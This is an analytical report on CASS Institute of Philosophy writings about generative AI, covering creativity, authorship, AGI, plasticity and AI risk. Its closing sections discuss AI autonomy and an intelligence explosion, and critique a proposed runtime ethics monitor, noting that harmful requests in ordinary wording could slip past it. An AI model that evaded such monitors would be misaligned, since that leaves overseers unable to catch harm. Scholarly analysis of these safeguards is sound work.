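# The CASS Institute of Philosophy on generative AI and ChatGPT since 2023

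## The institute, its authors and the texts they have published

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), in Beijing, is China's leading institution for philosophy and the social sciences. It is a ministry-level body under the State Council, China's cabinet, and serves as both a research body and a think tank. The Institute of Philosophy is one of its forty or so research institutes. Several of the institute's members have written or spoken publicly about generative AI since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The main author among them is Duan Weiwen, a philosopher of technology.

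The government created the academy in May 1977 by splitting the Department of Philosophy and Social Sciences off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The two academies are easy to confuse, and both are named in Chinese reports on AI. Natural scientists and engineers stayed in the older academy, so an AI researcher there works for a different institution from Duan's.

CASS also advises China's leaders. Between December 2002 and April 2016, 32 of the scholars who briefed the Politburo at its study sessions came from CASS, more than twice as many as from any other organisation. Chen Daoyin, a former professor at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, has described CASS as more a body that formulates party ideology than an academic institution. That description is a poor fit for at least one of the texts. The 23 references in Duan Weiwen and Yu Meng's (2024) *生成式人工智能时代的终身创造力培养*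 (*Lifelong Creativity Cultivation in the Era of Generative Artificial Intelligence*) range from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze to the computer scientist Richard Sutton and include no party documents. Still, Duan and Yu work inside the state, and a foreign reader can easily mistake a philosopher's opinion for a policy signal.

The Institute of Philosophy employs researchers and publishes *Zhexue Dongtai* (哲学动态, "Philosophical Trends"), an academic journal covered by the main Chinese citation index for the social sciences. Duan (2024), *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建* (*The Road to Artificial General Intelligence and the Rebuilding of Human Intelligence's Plasticity*), is an essay on general AI that appeared in the journal's ninth issue of that year. Duan's creativity paper appeared in another journal, *Studies on Science Popularization* (科普研究), as part of a special topic on generative AI with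 contributions from five experts. According to the editors' note, that journal and the institute planned the topic together. Because Duan's own institute was the publisher or co-organiser in both cases, the papers' publication is weak evidence of what philosophers elsewhere in China think of them, though it does not count against their quality.

### Duan Weiwen and the other members

According to the Berggruen Institute's biography *Weiwen Duan*, from a 2020–2021 fellowship at the think tank's China centre, Duan took a first degree in physics at Central China Normal University, then a master's and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China. Duan later held visiting posts at Oxford, Pittsburgh and the Colorado School of Mines.

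Before ChatGPT, Duan worked mainly on the ethics of information technology, with books on cyberspace (2002) and the ethical foundations of "information civilization" (2020). Duan also wrote a book on what makes science acceptable (2014), and focused on big data and AI in the later years of this period. For the Berggruen fellowship, Duan planned a report on facial recognition and what China could learn from other societies' attitudes to it.

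The sources give different posts for Duan in different years. At the time of the fellowship, Duan headed the institute's department of philosophy of science and technology and directed a CASS research centre on science, technology and society. The 2024 creativity paper lists Duan as a professor in the School of Philosophy at the University of CASS, the academy's own university, and a researcher (研究员, a rank equivalent to full professor) at the Institute of Philosophy. The latest source is a July 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (*Risk Shifts and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence*), by Yang Qingfeng, Chen Danni and colleagues (2026). It lists Duan among its expert advisers and gives the affiliation only as "CASS". Duan was therefore still at the academy in mid-2026, but it is unclear whether Duan still heads the department.

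Public money pays for this work. The creativity paper credits a major project of the National Social Science Fund, number 17ZDA028, whose title translates roughly as "Philosophical research on the intelligence revolution and the prospect of humanity's deep technologization". The last phrase (深度科技化), which is awkward in Chinese too, means that people and their lives become thoroughly technological. Duan is the project's chief researcher, and the Berggruen Institute gives its term as 2017 to 2022, so Duan was asking how machines change human beings well before ChatGPT was released. The paper also credits a grant from a CASS programme for new and interdisciplinary fields.

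Yu Meng, who co-wrote the creativity paper, lists only the School of Philosophy at the University of CASS as an affiliation, so the paper is at most half the institute's work.

Two other researchers at the institute have discussed AI at some length. Zhao Tingyang published a book on AI in 2022 and a revised edition in 2026. Zhao is also a member (学部委员) of CASS, a lifelong title that is the highest the academy awards and is open only to its own people. Zhou Guoping, a research fellow whom *China Daily* calls a "renowned philosopher", gave a speech on AI and human values in Shenzhen in May 2026.

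### The basic terms

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound, video or code from patterns learned in large amounts of data. He Wei (2024) lists much the same products in *生成式人工智能技术的伦理风险及负责任创新治理研究* (a study of the technology's ethical risks and responsible innovation). In *超越 ChatGPT* (*Beyond ChatGPT*), the economist Chen Yongwei (2023) contrasts generative AI with the older "analytical AI" and dates ChatGPT's release to 30 November 2022. By Chen's figures, ChatGPT passed a million users in five days and a hundred million in under two months, which helps explain why philosophers felt they had to respond.

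ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then usually trained further to follow instructions. Xu Yingjin (2023), in *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* (*ChatGPT, Which Lacks the Ability to Build Knowledge Graphs*), divides this training into four stages. In pre-training, the system converts a huge amount of text from the internet into small units called tokens and learns which token tends to follow which. In Xu's example, after processing enough text, the system predicts 而且 ("but also") when it is given 不但 ("not only"), though nobody has taught it grammar. The other three stages use human input. The model is trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), a second model learns to score answers the way human judges would (reward modelling), and the first model is then adjusted to favour answers that score well (reinforcement learning).

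A hallucination is fluent output that is false or invented. Writing in 2023 about that year's ChatGPT, Xu attributes hallucinations to the training itself, which gives the model a statistical imitation of human knowledge without people's ability to distinguish clearly between what they know and what they don't.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds them. Yang and colleagues use roughly these definitions and add that an AGI system could learn, reason and plan across fields and apply what it learned in one to another. Zhao Tingyang's definition of AGI is stricter. In an interview with the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, available on China Military Online as *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？* (*Can AI Gain Subjectivity and Truly Surpass Humans?*), Zhao requires a language model, a "world model"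 and a "large consciousness model" working together, and reserves "super AI" for a machine that has become an independent subject. Passing every test of intellectual work would not be enough under Zhao's definition, so two authors can agree on what machines do and still disagree on whether AGI has arrived.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. Existential risk is the narrower and worse risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be catastrophic, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild.

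Chinese philosophers often write of 存在论风险, which a dictionary or translation program may well translate as "existential risk", though "ontological risk" is closer. Yang and colleagues use it for changes in how people live and in the structure of their existence, and contrast it with "empirical" risks such as misinformation, misuse and hallucination. Zhao likewise calls AI an "ontological event" (存在论事件), meaning one that alters the way people exist, and puts language and agriculture in the same class. Neither term on its own means that humans will go extinct.

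### The texts from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the texts whose author, outlet and link to the institute can be confirmed. The English title of the creativity paper comes from the journal, and the *China Daily* report appeared in English. The other English titles are translations.

| Date | Author or speaker, and affiliation | Title | Outlet | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, no. 2 | Duan and Yu; Duan at the Institute of Philosophy and the University of CASS, Yu at the University of CASS | *Lifelong Creativity Cultivation in the Era of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (生成式人工智能时代的终身创造力培养) | *Studies on Science Popularization* | Signed journal paper |
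| 2024, no. 9 | Duan; Institute of Philosophy and University of CASS | *The Road to Artificial General Intelligence and the Rebuilding of Human Intelligence's Plasticity* (走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建) | *Zhexue Dongtai* | Signed journal essay |
| 2026 | Zhao Tingyang; Institute of Philosophy | *When AI Thinks Independently: The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (当AI独立思想：人工智能的神话或悲歌) | Commercial Press | Book, revised from the 2022 edition |
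| 22 May 2026 | Zhou Guoping; Institute of Philosophy | *Forum: Embracing AI while preserving human spirit in digital age* | *China Daily* | Journalist's report of a speech |
| Autumn 2026 | Zhao Tingyang; Institute of Philosophy | *Can AI Truly Surpass Humans?* (AI能否真正超过人类) | *Guangming Daily* | Interview |
| Not confirmed | Duan, for the Institute of Philosophy, with many other contributors | Joint report | World Internet Conference | Joint report |

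The table has no confirmed entry for 2025 and none that is certainly from 2023. These gaps in the record do not show that the institute's members wrote nothing in those years.

Two texts by Zhao fall just outside the scope of this report. The first edition of *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能的神话或悲歌) came out in 2022, before large language models drew wide attention to the subject. Yang and colleagues also cite Zhao's 2023 article "Historicity and Ontological Events", from the journal *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), but for a general definition of ontological events, and its title suggests that it is about the philosophy of history.

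The table omits the Fudan report because Duan did not write it. A group of twelve wrote the report, and Duan was one of its nine expert advisers. The writers can name an adviser whose opinion they use, as they do with Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University. Duan's listing as an adviser in the front matter is not enough reason to credit Duan with the report's argument about superintelligence.

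### What each kind of text can show

Signed papers are the best evidence of what an author thinks, because the author chose the wording and the order of the argument, and a reader can check each step against its sources. The claims in the creativity paper belong to Duan and Yu jointly, since nothing in it shows who contributed what. Zhao's book has a single author, and comparing its two editions could also show how Zhao's thinking changed after ChatGPT.

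The World Internet Conference report is a joint work, so its wording is what a group could accept. It lists Duan as the only contributor from the Institute of Philosophy, alongside people from Huawei, Tencent, Intel and IBM, staff of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecoms standards), and a scholar from CASS's separate Institute of Law. Companies that build and sell AI systems therefore helped to produce the text. Duan may well have drafted some sentences and merely accepted others, but readers can't tell which from the list of names.

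Interviews contain real statements, but a journalist asks the questions and picks what to print, and these choices can greatly affect how an interview reads, as Zhao's shows. Sina Finance's *光明日报专访赵汀阳* (2026), a preview that *Guangming Daily*'s interview studio released on 23 September, leads with the remark that with AI the wolf has really come. In the printed interview, the reporter Chen Xue introduces the image by asking whether AI is another case of crying wolf, and Zhao answers in the same terms. The strong answer is Zhao's own, but someone who saw only the preview would think he chose the image too. The interview's original headline was about whether AI can truly surpass humans. When China Military Online reposted it on 10 October, the new headline added the question of whether AI can gain "subjectivity", meaning the standing of an independent subject.

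A reported speech is even weaker evidence. In *Forum*, the *China Daily* reporter Zhou Mo (2026) paraphrases Zhou Guoping in English. The report is enough to establish that Zhou Guoping spoke about AI on 22 May 2026 and to show the general direction of the remarks, but not to support an argument about the exact meaning of a word.

None of these texts is an official position of the Institute of Philosophy. The institute would have to declare such a position itself, and neither an author's affiliation nor publication in *Zhexue Dongtai* amounts to that. The closest thing to an institutional statement is the note above the creativity paper, in which the journal's editors call for AI to develop "forward, upward and toward the good" (向前、向上、向善). But this is the editors' own statement, and all they report about the institute is that it helped to plan the issue.

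## Journal papers on creativity, authorship and knowledge

The special topic that carried Duan and Yu's creativity paper has four other papers, all by authors at universities outside CASS:

- Yan Hongxiu and Yang Yingyu, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that debates on AI ethics neglect users, and they draw up a grid of duties for them.
- Yang Qingfeng, of Fudan University, wants science popularizers to present AI as an agent and an environment instead of a tool.
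- Liu Yongmou and Wu Mingwei (2024), of Renmin University of China, warn in *AIGC对人类智能的冲击与提升公民科学素质的可能路径* (on AI-generated content and scientific literacy) that over-reliance on AI may weaken people's own intelligence. They propose using the same tools to teach science.
- Li Jianmin, of Shandong University of Technology, treats public understanding of generative AI as a collective responsibility.

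Duan and Yu ask what creativity is if machines can have it, and what people should then learn over a lifetime. Economists used to expect automation to spare creative workers, because much of their skill is tacit and nobody can write it down as rules. Duan and Yu think generative AI means designers and writers can no longer count on being spared.

Their opening evidence is that leading models score in the top 1% of people on standard tests of divergent thinking. A larger comparison by Huang Difang and co-authors, which the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science in Beijing reported in December 2025, was less favourable to the models. It analysed answers from 9,198 people and a range of language models on a task in which they had to give words as unrelated as possible. People and models had about the same average score, but people's scores varied more, and the best people beat GPT-4 and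 DeepSeek. Those models are now old, so the study corrects the 2024 claim but doesn't show how a current model would score.

### Three kinds of creativity

Duan and Yu take their classification from Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of AI, who described three kinds of creativity in a 2009 article. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as in a collage or a symphony that imitates a cuckoo. Exploratory creativity produces something new within an accepted style or theory. Transformational creativity changes the style or theory itself, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. The example is the chemist August Kekulé, who could propose a ring structure for benzene only after giving up the assumption that carbon atoms form open chains.

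Boden did not rank the three kinds of creativity. Against most people's expectations, she thought combinational creativity was the hardest to program, because computers lacked the knowledge of the world needed to discard worthless combinations. Duan and Yu reply that large models have partly solved this problem. They also think "AI scientists" are becoming partners in exploratory work. They leave open whether models can make and change rules for themselves, an ability they treat as the threshold of an intelligence explosion.

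Other philosophers doubt that language models can be transformational at all. Wang Jinlin (2025) of Fudan, in *“生成式理性”* ("Generative Rationality"), reports Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi's view that a system which predicts the next word will tend toward safe, likely text. Mathematical work in 2026 has not clearly settled the question. In May, an AI-generated counterexample disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem about points in a plane. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the counterexample drew on methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem did not usually use. This is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, and it was enough to solve the problem.

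### Parallel intelligence

Duan and Yu complain that most arguments about machine creativity judge it by the standard of the human mind. They ask instead what the machine's intelligence is, and call it "parallel intelligence", meaning that generative AI does work comparable to a person's in taking in data and producing content, but does it in an entirely different way. In their view, people think through concepts, reasons and meanings, and their bodies affect everything they perceive, while models work in a space of probabilities.

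Two board games illustrate the difference. A player of Chinese chess moves a horse to open up its path, and a Go player gives up a corner to gain influence over the centre and take more territory later. A program may make the same moves without these reasons, choosing each only because it gives the highest probability of winning.

The contrast is useful, but the technical description is poor. Duan and Yu use "probability" for both a Go program's estimate of its chance of winning and a language model's estimate of which piece of text is likely to come next. They also write that AI can calculate to the last move of a game, but Go has far too many possible continuations for that. Programs search some of them and rely on a trained estimate for the rest.

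Duan and Yu's account of language has a similar fault. They say a model generates text from the "linear distance" between units of language, but modern models use attention, a mechanism trained to weigh each earlier piece of text. A word many pages back can therefore count for more than the one just before. The omission is odd, because they list attention among the things the public should learn about.

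The paper's claim of "near-total data" (全数据) matters more, because several later steps depend on it. Xue Gang (2024), an editor at the CASS journals press, writes in *生成式人工智能将改变学术研究方式* (*Generative AI Will Change How Academic Research Is Done*) that developers capture only a tiny part even of public data and cannot reach specialist private collections. But models hold far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and this weaker claim is enough to support parallel intelligence, though not everything else in the paper.

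### Creation as making the latent actual

Drawing on Hegel and Deleuze, Duan and Yu argue that creation makes actual what already exists in latent form in its producer, rather than making something from nothing, as people usually think. A model's output is latent in its training data long before anyone types a prompt, whereas a person has to gather knowledge and materials first, so what they create becomes latent only just before they create it.

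They then measure an output's creativity by how improbable it is. A model always produces output that is fairly probable for that model, so the output has little creativity relative to the model. For a reader with narrower knowledge, the same output may be very improbable and therefore highly creative.

In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose, for illustration, that an output has probability 0.2 for the model and 0.001 for a person. The same output then carries about 2.3 bits of surprise for the model and about 10 for the person.

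This explains well why a model's routine answer can seem inspired to a user, but it fails as a definition of creativity. Ten letters picked at random carry about 47 bits, and nobody would call them a creative work. Length also distorts the measure. If a model gives each word in a 100-word passage a probability of one half, the whole passage carries 100 bits, so even a dull paragraph is extremely improbable.

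For this reason, most psychologists define creativity by usefulness as well as novelty. Duan and Yu see usefulness as a restriction people impose because their time is scarce, and argue that machines can generate freely without it. But they ask people to select the useful or beautiful outputs, since carrying out an idea takes limited materials. Their account therefore still relies on judgments of value, and most of the interesting work is now in the selection.

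### Patents and copyright

This theory has a practical test in patent law, where an invention normally qualifies only if it would not have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. Duan and Yu, following a 2022 *Nature* comment by Alexandra George and Toby Walsh, see a dilemma when AI is the inventor, because human examiners know too little to judge its inventions, while an AI examiner with nearly all knowledge would find them all obvious.

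The first half is a real difficulty, though the legal test concerns an imagined skilled person, not the examiner's own learning. The second half doesn't follow. Having all the ingredients doesn't make a combination obvious, even to the system that has them. If it did, AI companies would not need to use so much computation on hard problems.

On copyright, Duan and Yu observe that a model draws on so many works that nobody can trace what it took from any particular one. They take this to show that people's originality also grows out of long exposure to others' work. They do not say whether the owners of those works deserve payment, or who should own the output. Xu Yingjin of Fudan starts from the same fact in a second paper from 2023, *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (*The "They", Self-Deception and Chat Software*), and sees a loss of accountability, because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper or search engine, does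 not show readers who made a statement. Wang notes that developers can connect a model to a library and have it cite what it retrieves. This helps readers check claims, but it does not help novelists whose style the model learned in training.

### Does group creativity fall?

Duan and Yu expect AI to speed up individual work, especially for early users and less skilled people, but ready-made suggestions may also confine people's imagination to set patterns from the start. They write that the group's creativity will inevitably decline (必然下滑) as more people adopt AI.

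The best-known evidence for this is an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024. According to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received plot ideas from AI, but those stories were more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations. The second figure comes from only a few comparisons, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

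Later work shows that the fall depends on how people use the machine. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define a group's diversity as the average dissimilarity of two works picked at random. If a share *x* of the group uses AI, diversity is

D(x) = (1 − x)² · D_H + x² · D_A + 2x(1 − x) · D_HA

Here D_H is the average dissimilarity between two works made without AI, D_A between two made with it, and D_HA between one of each. With invented values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 respectively, diversity is 0.60 when nobody uses AI, rises to about 0.62 when 30% of people do, returns to 0.60 when half do, and falls to 0.40 when everybody does. A few AI users increase diversity because their work differs from everyone else's, even if it is fairly uniform.

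Nguyen and colleagues then collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, 50 for each combination of task and working method. Diversity fell most steeply when users simply copied one model's answers. When the AI supplied ideas and people did the writing, full adoption produced more diverse hypotheses than human-only work, but slightly less diverse stories. Using five models and a range of personas also raised diversity in most settings. The researchers simulated adoption rates by mixing samples, so the experiment does not show how people would choose to use AI.

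Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, tracked stories that 879 people and copies of GPT-4o passed along and rewrote over 25 rounds. Stories in the mixed networks grew more diverse and ended as the most diverse, while those in the AI-only networks started out highly diverse and became less so. Raters still gave the AI-only stories the highest marks for creativity, about 3.6 out of 5 against 2.3 for the mixed networks. Duan and Yu's prediction does not distinguish diversity from creativity, which diverged in this study.

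The evidence from outside the laboratory favours them. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million research papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but AI adoption shrinks the range of topics by 4.63% and engagement between scientists by 22%. The study covers AI tools in general, not just generative ones, and scientists who take up AI may differ from the rest in other ways. Overall, a decline looks likely where many people take finished work from the same model, though "inevitably" is too strong.

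### Human guidance and the Jacobian conjecture

In their Chinese abstract, Duan and Yu describe AI as developing into a "relatively independent" subject of creation (具有相对独立性的创造主体). The English abstract uses the weaker phrase "relatively autonomous creative force". In the body, they write that people are still the subject of creation and that AI will need human guidance for a long time. Elsewhere they compare it to a baby in swaddling clothes, though they expect it to gain autonomy later. The body is a better guide than the abstracts to their considered view of the AI of 2024.

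The claim about guidance has since been tested in mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map shows whether the map can be undone near a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the whole map.

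On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) shows in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* how quickly anyone can check it. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points in three-dimensional space to the same point, so it has no inverse. The two-dimensional case remains open.

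Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force could have found the counterexample. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports 1,329 equations against 360 adjustable coefficients. This is evidence against Duan and Yu's slogan that "brute-force computation" (暴力计算) has surpassed general intelligence, since computing power would have failed without a good idea of where to look. Van den Essen later reached a counterexample with elementary mathematics in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). He had worked on the conjecture since 1985, so a route that humans could have found went unnoticed for decades.

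People still played a part in these results. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The human part was smaller still in a related case. According to *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), the prompt to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro mentioned the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture and asked if another conjecture might also fail in some small case. The model produced a counterexample with no further help. Duan and Yu are still right about these cases if "guidance" means asking the question, but they are out of date if it means steering the work.

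### Judgement as the remedy

Duan and Yu advise developing creativity and humanistic literacy in technology together, in a "double helix". Scientific and technical literacy covers how the machines work, including statistical thinking and probability, while humanistic literacy helps people judge what technology is for and where it should stop. Their central concept is judgement, which they take from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith and describe as reliable, fair and faithful to the real world. Machines supply many possibilities, and people choose among them while keeping to a single purpose. They think society should decide how to teach this, rather than leaving it to engineers alone.

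The paper does not explain why an ordinary user would do any better than the patent examiner it describes, who cannot judge an AI's invention because the AI knows too much.

The Jacobian case suggests part of an answer. The counterexample took decades to find but only a brief calculation to confirm, so human judgement can keep up wherever a quick test exists. A new theory of history or a proposed school reform has no such test, yet Duan and Yu want judgement to do most in these cases. They offer no curriculum and no way to measure whether the training works. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues point to at least one concrete habit, which is taking ideas from the machine but writing the final version oneself.

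### Xu Yingjin's objection

Xu argues that ChatGPT combined the old chatbot with deep learning but brought no real scientific innovation, and that its success came from "brute" investment in huge amounts of human-labelled data. Because training rewards what most people accept, the system repeats the views of Heidegger's "they" (常人), the anonymous crowd whose opinions people adopt without thinking. Xu argues that ChatGPT would have marked Copernicus's theory wrong for ever if it had existed in Ptolemy's time.

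Xu also tested ChatGPT on 17 February 2023 by asking it to write the last exchange between Brutus and Caesar. The first attempt made Brutus a helpless tool of events and wished Caesar's soul peace in heaven, which is out of place for a Roman before Christianity. The writing improved when Xu gave hints about the history. When he added that both men loved the same woman, ChatGPT had Brutus announce that his love was above politics, whereas a good playwright would have had him hide the private motive behind the public one. Xu wrote a better version himself and concluded that future versions of ChatGPT would fail too.

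The criticism of the dialogue is convincing, but the forecast rests on a single session that Xu held with one early model and judged himself. Part of his reasoning is also outdated. He thought that deep learning could handle only short passages and so could never relate distant parts of a novel, but current models can take in a whole novel at once.

Duan and Yu do not cite Xu, but their argument allows a reply. They would call it a mistake to dismiss a result because mere computation produced it, and they cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton argues that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. They can also grant that a model offers something like humanity's average creativity and still argue that the average of so much material will surprise any one person. The Jacobian counterexample strengthens this reply,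 because a proof does not need majority support. Xu's worry still applies where results cannot be checked so firmly, and the experiments in which users of a single model converge on similar stories are fairly good evidence for it.

### Who wrote the paper?

Xue directly addresses whose name should go on a scholarly article, a question Duan and Yu say little about. Xue works for the Social Sciences in China Press (中国社会科学杂志社), the CASS journals press, not the Institute of Philosophy.

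Xue tells journal editors who fear unknowingly publishing machine-written papers not to worry. He would accept some use of language models in writing papers, but leaves the practical rules to others. He gives two reasons why the author is still human. First, the core of a paper is its topic, claims and logical structure, which a person can supply even if a model reviews the literature and fills in the argument. Second, authorship requires a self that can refer to itself and has its own drive to write, which generative AI lacks. Xue also says that generative AI lacks creativity and imagination, a view that conflicts with Duan and Yu's.

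Xue's own article already gives grounds to doubt the first reason. A few paragraphs later he writes that models are beginning to build a paper's logical framework, so that a person might provide only the topic. The Gaussian moments paper goes further, since ChatGPT produced the central construction and Claude an improved one. Its human author discloses this and accepts full responsibility for every claim. Wang would describe such authorship as spread across the people who choose the data, build the model and write the prompt. That may accurately describe how a text came about, but a journal still needs someone to answer for the errors. For that purpose, the Gaussian moments author's statement is more useful than Xue's test of who supplied the core.

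## Essays on general AI and the danger to humanity

Duan and Yu's creativity paper mentions danger only briefly. Duan came closer to the subject later in 2024, in the *Zhexue Dongtai* essay on AGI. Duan writes in the abstract that generative AI now shows intelligence comparable to people's, so AGI is becoming a goal people can keep getting closer to. Duan gives no date for AGI there and does not claim that anyone has built it.

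### Why language models opened the road

In Duan's view, a large language model picks up the structure of the world and gives insight into human behavior. When people interact with it, it becomes a mirror of their own intelligence. Duan also calls it a "synthetic intelligence" (合成智能) because it comes from human data.

In their paper on creativity, Duan and Yu cite the scientist Stephen Wolfram's view that ChatGPT succeeded with language because language is simpler than it looks. They conclude that AI is squeezing the "water" (水分) out of human skills, meaning that it exposes the ones that were always repetitive and mechanical. In their view, people who relied on those skills must develop more creative ones or find a new niche among the machines.

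It is less clear how much understanding "reflecting the world" involves. In the same paper, Duan and Yu report Brian Cantwell Smith's objection that AI systems don't know what they are talking about, because they don't grasp that there is a world and that their representations are about it. A good map reproduces the layout of a city without understanding anything, so Duan can consistently hold that language models reflect the world and that they don't know what they are talking about. But if AGI needs the kind of understanding Smith describes, language models may be a smaller step toward it than Duan thinks.

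Liu Wei, of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, was more sceptical in the same issue. In *通用人工智能的现实困境* (*The Practical Difficulties of AGI*), Liu Wei requires an AGI system to handle unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and act on its own values, and thinks current methods can only do formal calculation in closed settings. The definition affects the question of danger because a machine that matches people at intellectual work might still do only what its owners ask, while one with its own values might pursue other goals. Duan's abstract doesn't say which kind of machine is closer to being built.

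### Plasticity as an answer to danger

Duan uses "plasticity" (可塑性) to mean people's capacity to reshape their own abilities in response to AI. Duan advises scholars to give both human and artificial intelligence more room for imagination and to ask how to make human intelligence more plastic, rather than only worry (一味忧惧) about whether AGI will harm humanity and imprison human nature.

The English abstract omits "nothing but", so it reads like advice to stop fearing the risks altogether. The Chinese wording is milder and probably closer to what Duan meant. It also concerns "humanistic reflection" (人文反思), which is work for philosophers and their colleagues, and leaves open what engineers and governments should do about safety. Liu Yongmou gives the humanities a different job in another article from that issue, *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* (*The Complex Faces of AGI*). Liu sees forecasts from the humanities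 as a way to criticise AGI's technical and social risks, and wants policymakers to examine those forecasts carefully, along with the claims of engineers and promoters.

Plasticity is a relevant answer to the fear about human nature. The creativity paper describes the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's worry that machines take over people's bodily skills, then their sensibility and finally their understanding, until people have lost their knowledge. Someone who keeps learning has some protection against this. But Stiegler's examples also show that people can lose abilities through plasticity, since those who adapt to a machine by letting it think for them have reshaped their abilities too. Duan therefore needs to say which changes are good, and the abstract offers no standard for this.

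Duan's advice mostly does not address the other fear, that AGI will harm humanity. An adaptable population is not much safer from an AI system that nobody can switch off, or from one that helps a small group make a weapon. Better-educated people might build AI more carefully or demand stricter laws, but this effect is indirect and would take years of schooling. The advice makes most sense as a plan for living with AI that is already under control.

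### The intelligence explosion and the infant

At one point in the creativity paper, Duan and Yu warn more bluntly that the ability to make and change rules raises the potential risk of AI to an unprecedented height. They call this ability "metacognitive" and treat it as the threshold for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself and each improvement speeds up the next. Margaret Boden had already pointed out that a program can contain rules for changing itself, such as genetic algorithms, which make random variations and keep the ones that work.

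Duan and Yu don't say what the risk is. The usual argument is that a system tested under one set of rules may behave differently under rules it has written for itself. But their sentence appears in a discussion of kinds of creativity, and they soon move on to the effects of AI at work. The sentence shows that they take the possibility seriously, but they don't develop a detailed view of catastrophe.

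They later compare today's AI to a baby. They write that after some further development, letting it create on its own will not be difficult once people have screened out (屏蔽) the possible ethical risks.

They then turn to Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology who died in 1989. In their account of his idea, people now appear to make AI create, but a future AI might look back and see them as only a filter that helped autonomous machines take shape, or as go-betweens that carried information between machines. Duan and Yu say they do not want to make anyone hostile to AI. They conclude that humans and machines cannot do without each other.

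That conclusion doesn't follow from Simondon's account. If people are a stage in the making of autonomous machines, the machines may need them for a while and then stop needing them. Duan and Yu give no reason to think the need will last, and the danger to humanity depends largely on what happens after it ends.

### Can people screen out the risks first?

Duan and Yu don't say how to tell when the screening is complete, or who would decide. "Ethical risks" is also a broad term, which can cover biased answers and invasions of privacy as well as disasters. Some of the risks of an autonomous system may appear only once it is acting autonomously, so screening it beforehand could miss them.

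It is also hard to tell a system that people have made safe from one that is still too weak to do much damage. Tests of a weak system may reveal little about how a stronger one would behave.

The AI system that Duan and Yu call a baby may be safe mainly because it is still weak. But their condition requires people to remove the risks before the system grows strong enough to act alone. That looks hard to achieve. Methods may improve, but the paper describes none that would meet the condition.

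Duan later advised on a report that takes a different approach. The English edition of the Fudan report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), proposes to watch an AI system for ethical conflicts while it runs ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). A monitor measures how much worse the system predicts each token than an ideal reference model does, and adds up the differences:

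F = Σ (L_system − L_reference)

L is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the token that came next. If F passes a threshold, set at 0.5 in the sample code, a slower program audits the case. If the system has received two contradictory commands, for example one to enter a home to save a life and another to stay out to protect privacy, it stops and sends an explanation to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.

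The sample code's obvious weakness is that it measures the system's surprise rather than the harm the system might do. A dangerous request in ordinary words may add almost nothing to F, while a harmless text that the system predicts just 0.01 per token worse than the reference would trigger an audit after about 50 tokens. The person in the house could also die while the system stops to ask a committee. Still, Yang and colleagues are more realistic than Duan and Yu in expecting conflicts to keep arising after the system is in use. They aim to catch more than 90% of these conflicts, so a system that barely met the target would miss nearly one in ten.

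None of this shows that Duan, as an adviser, has dropped the earlier condition. The biographical notes in the English edition place Duan at two other CASS bodies, a centre for promoting cultural development and one for promoting AI research, and don't mention the Institute of Philosophy. Duan may have left the institute by mid-2026, although both 2024 texts carry its name.

### Zhao Tingyang on machines that know themselves

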